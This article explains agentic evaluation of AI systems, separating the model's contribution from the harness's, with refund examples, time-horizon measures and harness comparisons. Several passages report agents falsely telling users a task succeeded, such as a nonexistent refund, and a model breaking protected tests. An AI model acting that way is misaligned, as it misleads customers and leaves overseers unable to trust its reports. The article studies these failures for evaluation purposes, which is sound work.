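# Agentic evaluation: testing an AI model together with its harness, and telling their gains apart

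## What an agentic evaluation tests

An agentic evaluation tests an AI system on a task that takes many steps. The system uses tools to act on an environment, such as a code repository, a web browser or a company's records, and a grader scores what it did. The system consists of a language model, which takes in text and puts out text, and a harness, which is the software that assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model requests, and determines when to stop. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold". Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for coding. A model running in a harness is an agent.

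Results usually appear under the model's name alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* because every such score comes from a model and a harness together. A higher score may reflect a better model, a better harness or a good fit between the two. Following one test from start to finish shows why these are hard to separate.

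### From one prompt to a loop

In a single-prompt evaluation, the simpler kind of test, the model gets one prompt and gives one answer, which a grader marks. This is also called a "single-turn" or "one-shot" evaluation, though "one-shot prompting" means putting one worked example in the prompt. According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, this was the main way of testing earlier language models. Such a test might quote a shop's returns policy, describe a customer who wants to return a water bottle, and ask how much money she should get. The model writes "$54.04", the grader matches it to the answer key, and the test ends without the model issuing a refund.

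In an agentic evaluation, an agent has to make the refund for the same customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop for tests of this sort, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and fifteen tools, seven of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer. In a simplified version of one of the tasks, she wants to return the bottle, and the agent has to record the correct refund in the company's database.

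The harness first builds the context, which is everything the model will read on this step. It combines standing instructions (including the returns policy), descriptions of the tools, and the customer's first message. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the standing instructions come from six modules that cover things like the agent's persona, its memory of earlier sessions, and the conventions for each tool.

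The model reads the context and proposes an action by emitting text in a prescribed format that names a tool and fills in the arguments, here to look up the customer's order. A proposal is not an executed action, as Guo, Hao and colleagues point out in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The harness then runs, rejects or repairs the proposal. In the customer-service tests of *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), a program checks that the proposer owns the tool and that the arguments are admissible before touching the database.

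The lookup returns an observation, which is the order record with its price and delivery status, or an error message if the lookup failed. The harness adds this to the history and builds the next context. This is necessary because the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. It can use the order number three steps later only because the harness has included the number in the context again.

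The model asks the customer to confirm, she agrees, the model calls the refund tool, and the harness runs the call. The loop continues until a stopping rule ends it. In τ-bench, the simulated customer sends a stop marker when she has finished. Even this simple case needs a careful rule, because if any message to the customer ended the attempt, an agent that paused to ask for confirmation would fail before it received the answer. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit* avoids this with a separate termination signal.

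A single-prompt test is the same loop with only one model call and no outside action. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as a degenerate case of running an agent.

### The terms

Anthropic's guide defines most of the vocabulary, and the refund shows what each term picks out.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | One test item with a success condition | Refund this customer $54.04 for the bottle |
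| Trial | One attempt at a task | One run, from her first message to the stop |
| Transcript | The full record of a trial | Every message, tool call and tool result |
| Outcome | The state of the environment, or the work product, at the end | The orders and refunds in the database |
| Grader | Whatever assigns the score: a program, a model or a person | A program that compares the database with the expected one |
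| Harness | The software that turns a model into an agent | Builds each context, runs the lookup and the refund, stops |
| Evaluation harness | Separate software that runs the test, records it and computes scores | Loads a fresh database, starts the agent, calls the grader |

A task usually gets several trials, because the same model in the same harness can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

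"Harness" and "evaluation harness" are easy to confuse because of how the word spread. Software testers used "test harness" before language models existed, for scripts that run code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers adopted the word for programs that run benchmarks, and it later spread to the software that drives an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) traces this history and separates the two senses by their loops. An evaluation harness runs an outer loop over tasks and collects each task's score after it ends. An agent's harness runs the inner loop within a single task, where each observation affects the next step. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs, "harness" means the outer program, so the word may refer to either loop in coding papers.

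### The message and the database

Suppose a trial ends with the model telling a customer, "Your refund has been issued." That message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the refund exists. The message could be false because the refund call returned an error and the model continued as if it had worked, or because the model never made the call. A grader that reads only the closing message would pass the trial in either case.

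Agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 transcripts from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that the agent asserted success in 45% of failed airline trials and 47% of failed retail trials. In one, the agent told a traveller that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. Advani classified the failures by the wording of the last message, so a truthful report of one action could be counted as a false claim of success if the trial failed for another reason. Human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a 200-transcript sample, which suggests the problem is small.

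The rate depends heavily on the setting. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of things, it was 3%. Advani does not claim that the checking caused the drop, because only one domain allowed it. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control a robot, found false success claims in 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts, depending on the agent. It separates false claims from missing ones, because an attempt can run out of budget before the agent reports anything. In one condition of *Experience Rot* (2026), where agents worked from out-of-date experience of a tool, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a reply reporting the task as done. Because the rate varies so much, no single discount on agents' own reports would recover the true success rate, and someone has to check the database.

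An agent can also check the results of its own actions, and this helps. In 184 of 350 runs from *Experience Rot*, the agent used the outdated form of a tool and did not read the record back afterwards; 183 of those runs failed. In another 97 runs, the agent made the same mistake but did read the record back, and 94 of those succeeded. Self-checking can still miss errors. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to collect two documents from a participant. It downloaded one, recorded the other as missing, and then verified its files without noticing the omission.

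An evaluation can grade the outcome mechanically. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, converts the final database and the expected one to a standard form and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each. A trial passes if the hashes match, so the same conversation always gets the same verdict.

The message still matters. A customer who gets her money but never hears how much has had poor service, so τ-bench scores both:

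$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct database, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as "54.04". Each is otherwise 0, so the product is 1 only when both conditions hold. The τ-bench paper acknowledges that an agent could still score 1 if it breached the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm. The breach would show only in the transcript. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test also grades conduct. It checks the database for a processed refund and a resolved ticket, checks the transcript for an identity check and a refund of at most $100, and has a model grade the tone of the conversation using a rubric, a list of statements to judge one by one.

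### A harness as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give a definition that makes the division of labour exact. They write a harness $h$ as three procedures, called $C_h$, $U_h$ and $T_h$, which between them take a model $m$ through a task $x$. The task supplies a starting state $s_0$, and each step of the loop then has three parts. First the harness builds a context from the current state:

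$$c_t = C_h(s_t)$$

Next the model responds to that context:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Then the harness acts on the response, which yields a new state and an observation:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x)$$

The loop goes round again for as long as $T_h(s_t)$ equals 0.

The subscript $t$ counts steps. The state $s_t$ consists of the history so far, any files or plan, the condition of the environment, and the remaining budget of tokens, time, money or attempts.

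$C_h$ takes the state and returns the context $c_t$, the text the model will read. The distribution $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible response from model $m$ to that text, and $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". So the model's response, $a_t$, can differ between two trials even when the context is the same.

Given the state, the response and the task, $U_h$ carries out the action, collects the observation $o_t$ and produces the next state $s_{t+1}$. The loop continues while the stopping rule $T_h$ returns 0. When the loop ends, the task's grader $R_x$ maps the transcript $\tau$, which includes the effects on the environment, to a score $Y = R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1.

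In the refund example, $s_t$ includes the whole database, while $c_t$ might hold the policy, the conversation and one order record. The response $a_t$ is the refund call. $U_h$ then writes the refund to the database and returns a confirmation, and $T_h$ checks whether the customer has finished.

The model appears in only one of the three expressions, and it responds to $c_t$, not $s_t$. If $C_h$ leaves out the line of policy that forbids a refund, even a stronger model cannot read it in $c_t$, though it may think to look it up. $U_h$ covers the environment's reaction as well as the harness's own work, so a fair comparison of two harnesses has to keep the environment identical, as Wang and colleagues do.

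Others define a harness differently. Guo and colleagues list six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification or governance. De Macedo is stricter and requires, among other things, that the choice of context depend on the content of the task, so a wrapper that only trims old text when space runs out would not count as a harness. The stricter definition may be useful for sorting products, but the broader one seems better for evaluation, because a crude wrapper also affects the score.

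### What the harness decides

Each procedure bundles several design decisions, and any of them can change a result while the model stays fixed.

Wang and colleagues built a small harness, MH-Lab, whose parts they could switch off one at a time. When they removed its planning instructions, along with the planning tool and the plan shown at every turn, GPT-OSS-120B stopped much earlier on browser tasks and completed fewer of them. The median trial fell from 176.5 turns to 63. Because these parts were removed together, the effect of the instructions' wording alone is unknown.

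Results also depend on which tools the harness offers and how it presents them. Some harnesses save space by hiding tools behind a search function. In MH-Lab, models found the right tool by searching but then called it by name, and the harness rejected the call because it required a special command. This happened at least once in 95 of 96 clinical-calculation trials with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Offering fewer tools can help. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel in which an agent succeeded more often after going from fifteen tools to two.

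As a trial goes on, its history can outgrow what the model can read at once, so the harness has to choose which parts to keep, shorten or drop. With a limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments) per request, Qwen's history overflowed in 67 of 72 browser trials when MH-Lab's summaries were switched off, and never when they were on. When the history overflows, the OpenClaw harness ends the trial with an error, whereas Hermes trims the history and continues.

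The harness also determines what happens after an error. Suppose the refund call names the wrong card and the database returns "payment not found". The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes such errors to the model as observations, so the model can try another card. If the harness crashed on the error instead, the task would fail. A harness can also remind a model that finishes without filing its answer. The ZeroClaw harness can do this, and it raised Qwen's score on questions about long patient histories, because Qwen often had the right answer but had not written it to the file. When Wang and colleagues tried a similar reminder in Hermes with GPT-OSS-120B, the model filed four more answers, but all four were wrong.

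A harness may also let the model hand part of the work to a sub-agent, which is another model call or loop with its own context. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search sub-agent to otherwise identical infrastructure reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

The stopping rule alone can determine the result. By default, ZeroClaw allows about eleven rounds of tool use and then drops the tool list from the context. An agent that spent those rounds on lookups would have no refund tool left to call, whichever model was running. Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 200 so that agents could complete their tasks.

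## When single prompts stop being enough

An agentic evaluation takes much more work to build and run than a list of questions. Evaluators have moved towards it anyway, partly because the best models now answer most single-prompt questions correctly. Companies also deploy systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and some abilities those systems need show up only over many steps.

A test is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen even when the questions were chosen because models had got them wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 such questions, and the five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Agentic tests saturate too. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within a year from 30% or 40% (Anthropic's guide gives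 both figures) to more than 80%. Saturation is therefore a reason to write harder tasks, though not necessarily longer ones.

Deployment is the better reason to move beyond single prompts. Someone who buys an agent to place orders wants to know whether the orders get placed. A single prompt can test whether a model knows how to place an order, but not whether an agent would manage to do it. To test that, WebArena, a test of agents that use web browsers, checks the shop's records as well as the page the agent ends on.

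Some abilities need many steps, such as recovering from errors, keeping track of what has happened, and knowing when to stop. A model that gives one answer never sees the consequences, so it has nothing to recover from. It also has little to keep track of, because the evaluator has put everything relevant in the prompt. When an agent debugs a complex system, however, each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. An agent can also give up too early, as GPT-OSS-120B did on browser tasks when its harness lacked its planning parts. A single-prompt test could not have shown this, because it always stops after one answer.

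### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and the model gets each step right with probability $p$. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{n}$$

If a task takes 50 steps and every step must be right, a model that is right 98% of the time at each step completes about 36% of tasks ($0.98^{50}$), while one that is right 99% of the time completes about 61%.

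A one-point difference per step becomes a 24-point difference on the whole task. On a single-prompt test made of 500 such steps, the weaker model would make about ten mistakes and the stronger about five, a gap that chance could easily produce. On 100 of the long tasks, the weaker model would complete about 36 and the stronger about 61. A team with only the single-prompt test might reasonably conclude that the stronger model was hardly worth the upgrade.

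Something like this may have happened at Qodo, a startup that makes code-review software. According to Anthropic, Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-prompt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built an agentic evaluation, which gave it a much clearer picture. Anthropic sells the model, and its two-sentence account gives no scores. The new tests presumably differed in difficulty as well as format. The case shows how a team can miss a gain, but not how often this happens.

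Real agents depart from the formula because they can notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes before they do any harm, its chance of success becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^{n}$$

At 98% accuracy per step, an agent that repairs half its mistakes succeeds on 61% of fifty-step tasks, the same as an agent that makes half as many mistakes and repairs none. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds on about 90%. Two models with equal accuracy on single prompts could therefore differ greatly as agents, and a test of single answers does not measure the repair rate $r$. Checking can have a large effect in practice. In *Experience Rot*, whether the agent read the record back distinguished nearly all the successes from the failures.

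Real mistakes are also not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small risk, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. Instead, some tasks seem to contain a step that this agent cannot do, so attempting them again does not help. One mistake can also cause another, since an agent that looks up the wrong order will probably get the refund wrong too. The formula shows how sensitive long tasks are to small differences, but I would not expect it to predict any particular agent's score.

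### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, focuses its measurements on task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To estimate it, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' guesses. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

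$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. For the GPT-5 agent, $h$ was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it to mean how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An evaluator cannot make a long task by stringing short ones together. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour horizon does not cover two hours' work by someone who already knows the code.

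*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones were running out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on the earlier tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

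The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

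The 27-hour figure applies to work that a program can check. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models had made some progress, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

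### What single prompts still reveal

Kelly and colleagues used only single prompts so that their results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness. They wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question belongs to a family of four that test the same skill with small changes. A family stayed in the test only if at least three of four people solved its original question.

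The researchers asked each model every question six times and scored how consistently it was right. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83% but a $\text{pass}^4$ of only 5/15, or 33%. The family score is the product of the four questions' $\text{pass}^4$ values, so it estimates the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

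This reveals differences that the ordinary score almost hides. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, reached only 92.4%. An evaluator whose question set looks saturated can therefore try asking each question several times before building anything more elaborate.

Single prompts also make it easier to find out what went wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to fix these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on vision. When an agent clicks the wrong button, someone has to work out whether it misread the screen or made a bad plan, and a question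 about a picture removes most of that doubt.

The scores can show that a weakness exists, but not how often a model errs in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. An agentic test can show how much the weakness matters in the work at hand.

### How far one score predicts the other

Predicting agentic scores from single-prompt scores would save a good deal of money, but its accuracy is limited because changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models, as in the SWE-bench Pro case that Zhang and colleagues report. Single-prompt scores don't depend on the agentic harness, so they can predict at most one of the two rankings.

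Models can also rank differently on different kinds of test. Claude Fable 5.2 came ninth in *Humanity's First Exam*, with a family score of 73.7%, well behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet these two models top Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. More than half the exam's questions involve pictures, so a poor result there may be a weak guide to coding ability. A high place on the index did not guarantee good work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

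Single-prompt and agentic scores will probably rise together across models of very different strength, because a weak model tends to do badly on both. That would not help a team choose between two models of similar strength. A team can run both kinds of test on the last several models it considered and check whether they rank the closely matched ones in the same order.

Agentic scores have a similar problem predicting real work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from Epoch's index with those that OpenAI and Google measured internally. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The tasks differ, so these ratios don't cleanly measure error, but they are a good reason to draw test tasks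 from the work the agent will do.

### What each kind costs

Much of the extra cost of an agentic test comes from the loop. Suppose a context starts at 2,000 tokens, each step adds 500, and the harness sends the whole history every time. Over 50 calls, the model reads

$$50 \times 2{,}000 + 500 \times (0+1+\dots+49) = 712{,}500$$

tokens, compared with 2,000 for a single prompt of the same starting size. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, as do harnesses that shorten the history, but the gap remains large.

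Staff time may matter more. *Humanity's First Exam* needs 3,264 answers per model and no environment, and across all 18 models only 5 of 58,752 trials failed because of an error in the evaluation harness. METR runs about 1,000 trials per model, six for each task. These should take about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check whether agents cheated or ran out of tokens. METR also has to choose and adjust a harness for each model before it starts, which a single-prompt test doesn't require.

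### Choosing between them

To decide whether single prompts are enough, a team can collect recent failures of the deployed system and check whether one prompt, containing everything the model had seen before the failure, would have exposed each one. Before launch, the team can instead use the checks that staff already run by hand. If a shop's agent quotes the wrong returns deadline with the policy in its context, a single prompt will reproduce the mistake. But if it issues a refund twice because the first call timed out, the test needs a database, a tool that can time out, and an agent that has to find out whether the first refund went through.

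Single-prompt tests are enough when the product gives one answer at a time, or when the test is of a single skill or decision. Anthropic's tests of whether Claude searches the web when it should included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A team can run tests like these after every change, which is rarely practical with long tasks.

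An agentic test is necessary when success means a change in the environment, when later steps depend on what earlier steps found, or when the agent has to recover from errors or decide that it has finished. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to see in a small sample.

Most teams that deploy agents will want to use single prompts for frequent checks and for tracing the cause of a failure, and agentic tasks for deciding whether to release. A test set of either kind is still worth running once scores are near 100%, since a sudden drop means that something has broken. If one model does better on single prompts and another does better on agentic tasks, the agentic result should normally determine which one to deploy, provided the test used the harness that customers will get.

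## Deciding whether the score is for the model, the harness or the pair

People run agentic evaluations for reasons other than choosing what to deploy. A researcher tracking progress wants to know whether models have improved, and a harness builder wants to know whether a change to the harness helped. A safety evaluator wants to know whether anyone could use a model to do something dangerous. An evaluator has to decide on the purpose first, because it determines which harness to run, how much the agent may spend, and what the score can show.

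| Who is asking | What the score is about | Harness to use | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A buyer choosing a product | The pair | The one the buyer will deploy, often native | The result may not hold if the buyer later changes the model |
| A researcher comparing models | The model | A common minimal one, or several | A common harness may suit some models better |
| A harness developer | The harness | The old and new versions, with the same models | The gain may depend on the models chosen |
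| A safety evaluator | The strongest pair someone could reasonably build | One tuned for the model | Too little tuning misses abilities, and too much can fit the test |

Harness developers usually need to test with more than one model. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses. GPT-5.6 Terra got its best average score in Goose, while Qwen3.8-27B got its worst there. Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through the command line. A developer who had tested Goose only with Terra would have missed this problem.

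For a safety evaluator, a success is more informative than a failure. If an agent breaks into a realistic test network, the danger exists, however much the harness contributed. If the agent fails, it might still have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's own capability evaluation as a lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that unless a claim about a model's capabilities describes the elicitation (the effort made to draw out the model's best performance), it is only a claim about a test set-up.

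Elicitation effort has to stop somewhere, and the usual standard is what an attacker could manage. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice requires elicitation that matches both potential misusers' capabilities and the model's expected use. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also ties the effort to attackers' resources, but the framework's reviewers wanted to know what resources it assumed.

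### Common, native and tuned harnesses

In a newsletter essay on running benchmarks, researchers at Epoch AI recommend using a standardized harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the frontier. They warn that customizing the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", or making changes that raise the test score without improving the agent elsewhere.

Epoch AI follows this advice on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The default harness is a simple loop, and the page also includes results from Claude Code and Codex. The loop has an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patching tool, which should reduce the advantage to either company's models. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded the loop, the environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and removed older results from the default graph; otherwise,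 the upgrade could have looked like progress in the models.

In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare a common harness to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wings in the same airflow instead of on different aircraft. They would not use Claude Code or Codex as the common harness, because each company designs its harness around its own models and often trains those models to suit it. A rival model's score would depend partly on how well it works with another company's tools.

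The analogy is imperfect because a shared harness can favour one developer's models, while air doesn't favour one manufacturer's wings. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5% in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. On the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 won by 57.7% to 53.4%. CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and got 54.7%, so the harness seems to explain only part of the gap between 50.5% and OpenAI's 57.7%. Terminus-2 lowered the score of a smaller model more, with GPT-5.4 nano scoring 37.4% there and 52.1% in Codex.

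A product's harness is not always better than a simple one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for either product over METR's own harnesses. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a test of coding agents on chains of requests, no model did better in any of three richer harnesses than in the minimal mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in Codex than in mini-swe-agent. It also broke protected tests more often in the other two richer harnesses, so a poor fit with Codex probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

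A researcher can avoid depending on one harness by using several. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking rules. The model qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first in a harness with a reviewer (93.6%) and last when it could reach the policy only through search (82.1%). The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, so the paper presents this as a warning about single-harness tests, not as a precise ranking. If a ranking holds across several harnesses, the evaluator can reasonably call it a ranking of models. Otherwise the evaluator has ranked model-harness pairs, and any reliability coefficient (an estimate of how well the ranking would repeat) should be calculated for pairs too.

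### How tuning can fit the test

If an evaluator tries ten prompts and keeps the best, part of that prompt's lead is probably luck on those particular tasks. The same applies to choosing a harness separately for each model. Yao and colleagues found that OpenCode was the best single harness for the ten models across the 274 general tasks in *Harness-Bench*. Giving each model its own best harness instead appears to add about 1.1 points to the average score. But when the researchers chose harnesses on some tasks and tested them on others, the gain was between −0.14 and +0.14 points.

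For full credit, however, which requires an agent to pass every check on a task, choosing a harness for each model still added 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points on the held-out tasks. Tuning can therefore bring real gains, but an evaluator has to measure them on tasks that weren't used for tuning. Each model should also get a similar amount of tuning effort. If a team spends a month adjusting the harness for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the difference in scores will partly reflect the extra tuning.

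### Whether the harness leaves the decisions to the model

A shared harness can also hide differences between models by doing their work for them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to fetch trade records page by page from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, fetched each page, cleaned the records and submitted them, while the models filled in a template.

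For a score to support a claim about the model, they argue, it has to meet this condition:

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

Here $D_{\text{claimed}}$ is the set of decisions the benchmark is claimed to measure, and $D_{\text{model}}$ is the set the harness leaves to the model. If a benchmark is claimed to measure recovery from errors, for example, the harness has to let the model decide what to do after an error. If the harness makes that decision itself, the evaluator can either give it back to the model or relabel the score as a score for the whole system. Relabelling is often enough for a buyer, who may not care whether the model or the harness handles retries.

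Models also have to differ in how they make the decision. In an intermediate version of the harness, models could retry a failed request or skip it. In 120 trials they never skipped, so this decision could not distinguish them.

The "double" in the title refers to a second fault, in the grader. The grader checked the form of a submission and what the agent reported about it, but did not compare the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records therefore scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

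To separate the two faults, the researchers ran seven models on one task, five times each, in the original harness and in a slim one that left every decision to the model. They scored each submission with the original grader and against the correct records. In the original harness, all seven models submitted identical data and got full marks for accuracy. In the slim one, four models still got full marks, while GPT-4o averaged 0.4 and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B got zero. The original grader also misjudged results from the slim harness, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.948 and GPT-5 0.768 although both had submitted perfect records.

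A slim harness can also bias the score, because it leaves routine work to the model as well as decisions. Here the model had to write out every record in a single call. Llama could fetch most of the records in the intermediate harness, but in the slim one it submitted an empty file. On a larger task, writing out 750 records would have taken about 40,000 tokens and the limit was 12,000 at most, so no model could have scored above 0.46, however good its decisions were.

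The condition seems right as a minimum, but a harness can meet it without being neutral. A model can make every relevant decision and still do better with one harness's prompts than with another's.

### Three models in four harnesses

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also looked for harness effects in τ-bench, whose grader passed their checks. They ran three models in the four harnesses that come with the benchmark, using the same 15 retail tasks and one trial per task. The same model simulated the customer in every run.

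| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-calling (structured tool calls) | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot (worked examples in the prompt) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act (actions written as text) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct (reasoning, then an action, as text) | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one harness and came last in another, and its score varied by 0.267, or four tasks, across harnesses. But when the researchers reran Sonnet in the tool-calling harness with nothing changed, it passed two tasks it had previously failed, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That increase was due to chance alone, and it was half the size of the largest harness effect in the table.

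With 15 tasks, a score of 0.733 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.89. Comparing harnesses on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, but not enough to establish a difference here. GPT-4o's results in its best and worst harnesses differed on eight tasks, with the better harness ahead on six and the worse on two. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 29% of the time. The difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level only if all eight tasks had favoured the same harness.

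ReAct came last for all three models, which suggests that it is a worse harness for these tasks. The models' order within each harness is much less certain, because it depends on differences of at most three tasks. The experiment gives a reason to test more than one harness, but it is too small to show that the harness changed which model was best.

### Choosing the budget

A comparison can give two agents equal tokens, equal money or equal time, or let each use as much of all three as helps. In an invented example, agent A's model costs \$2 per million tokens and runs on a slow server at 10,000 tokens a minute. Agent B's model costs \$10 per million tokens and runs at 50,000 tokens a minute. A does better when both have few tokens, but B improves more as the token limit rises.

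| Budget per task | A's tokens | A's success rate | B's tokens | B's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million tokens | 1 million | 50% | 1 million | 60% |
| \$2 | 1 million | 50% | 200,000 | 25% |
| \$10 | 5 million | 52% | 1 million | 60% |
| 20 minutes | 200,000 | 45% | 1 million | 60% |
| As much as helps | 5 million | 52% | 5 million | 80% |

Agent A does better than agent B on a budget of \$2 per task but worse on \$10, so the size of the budget can matter as much as the kind of budget.

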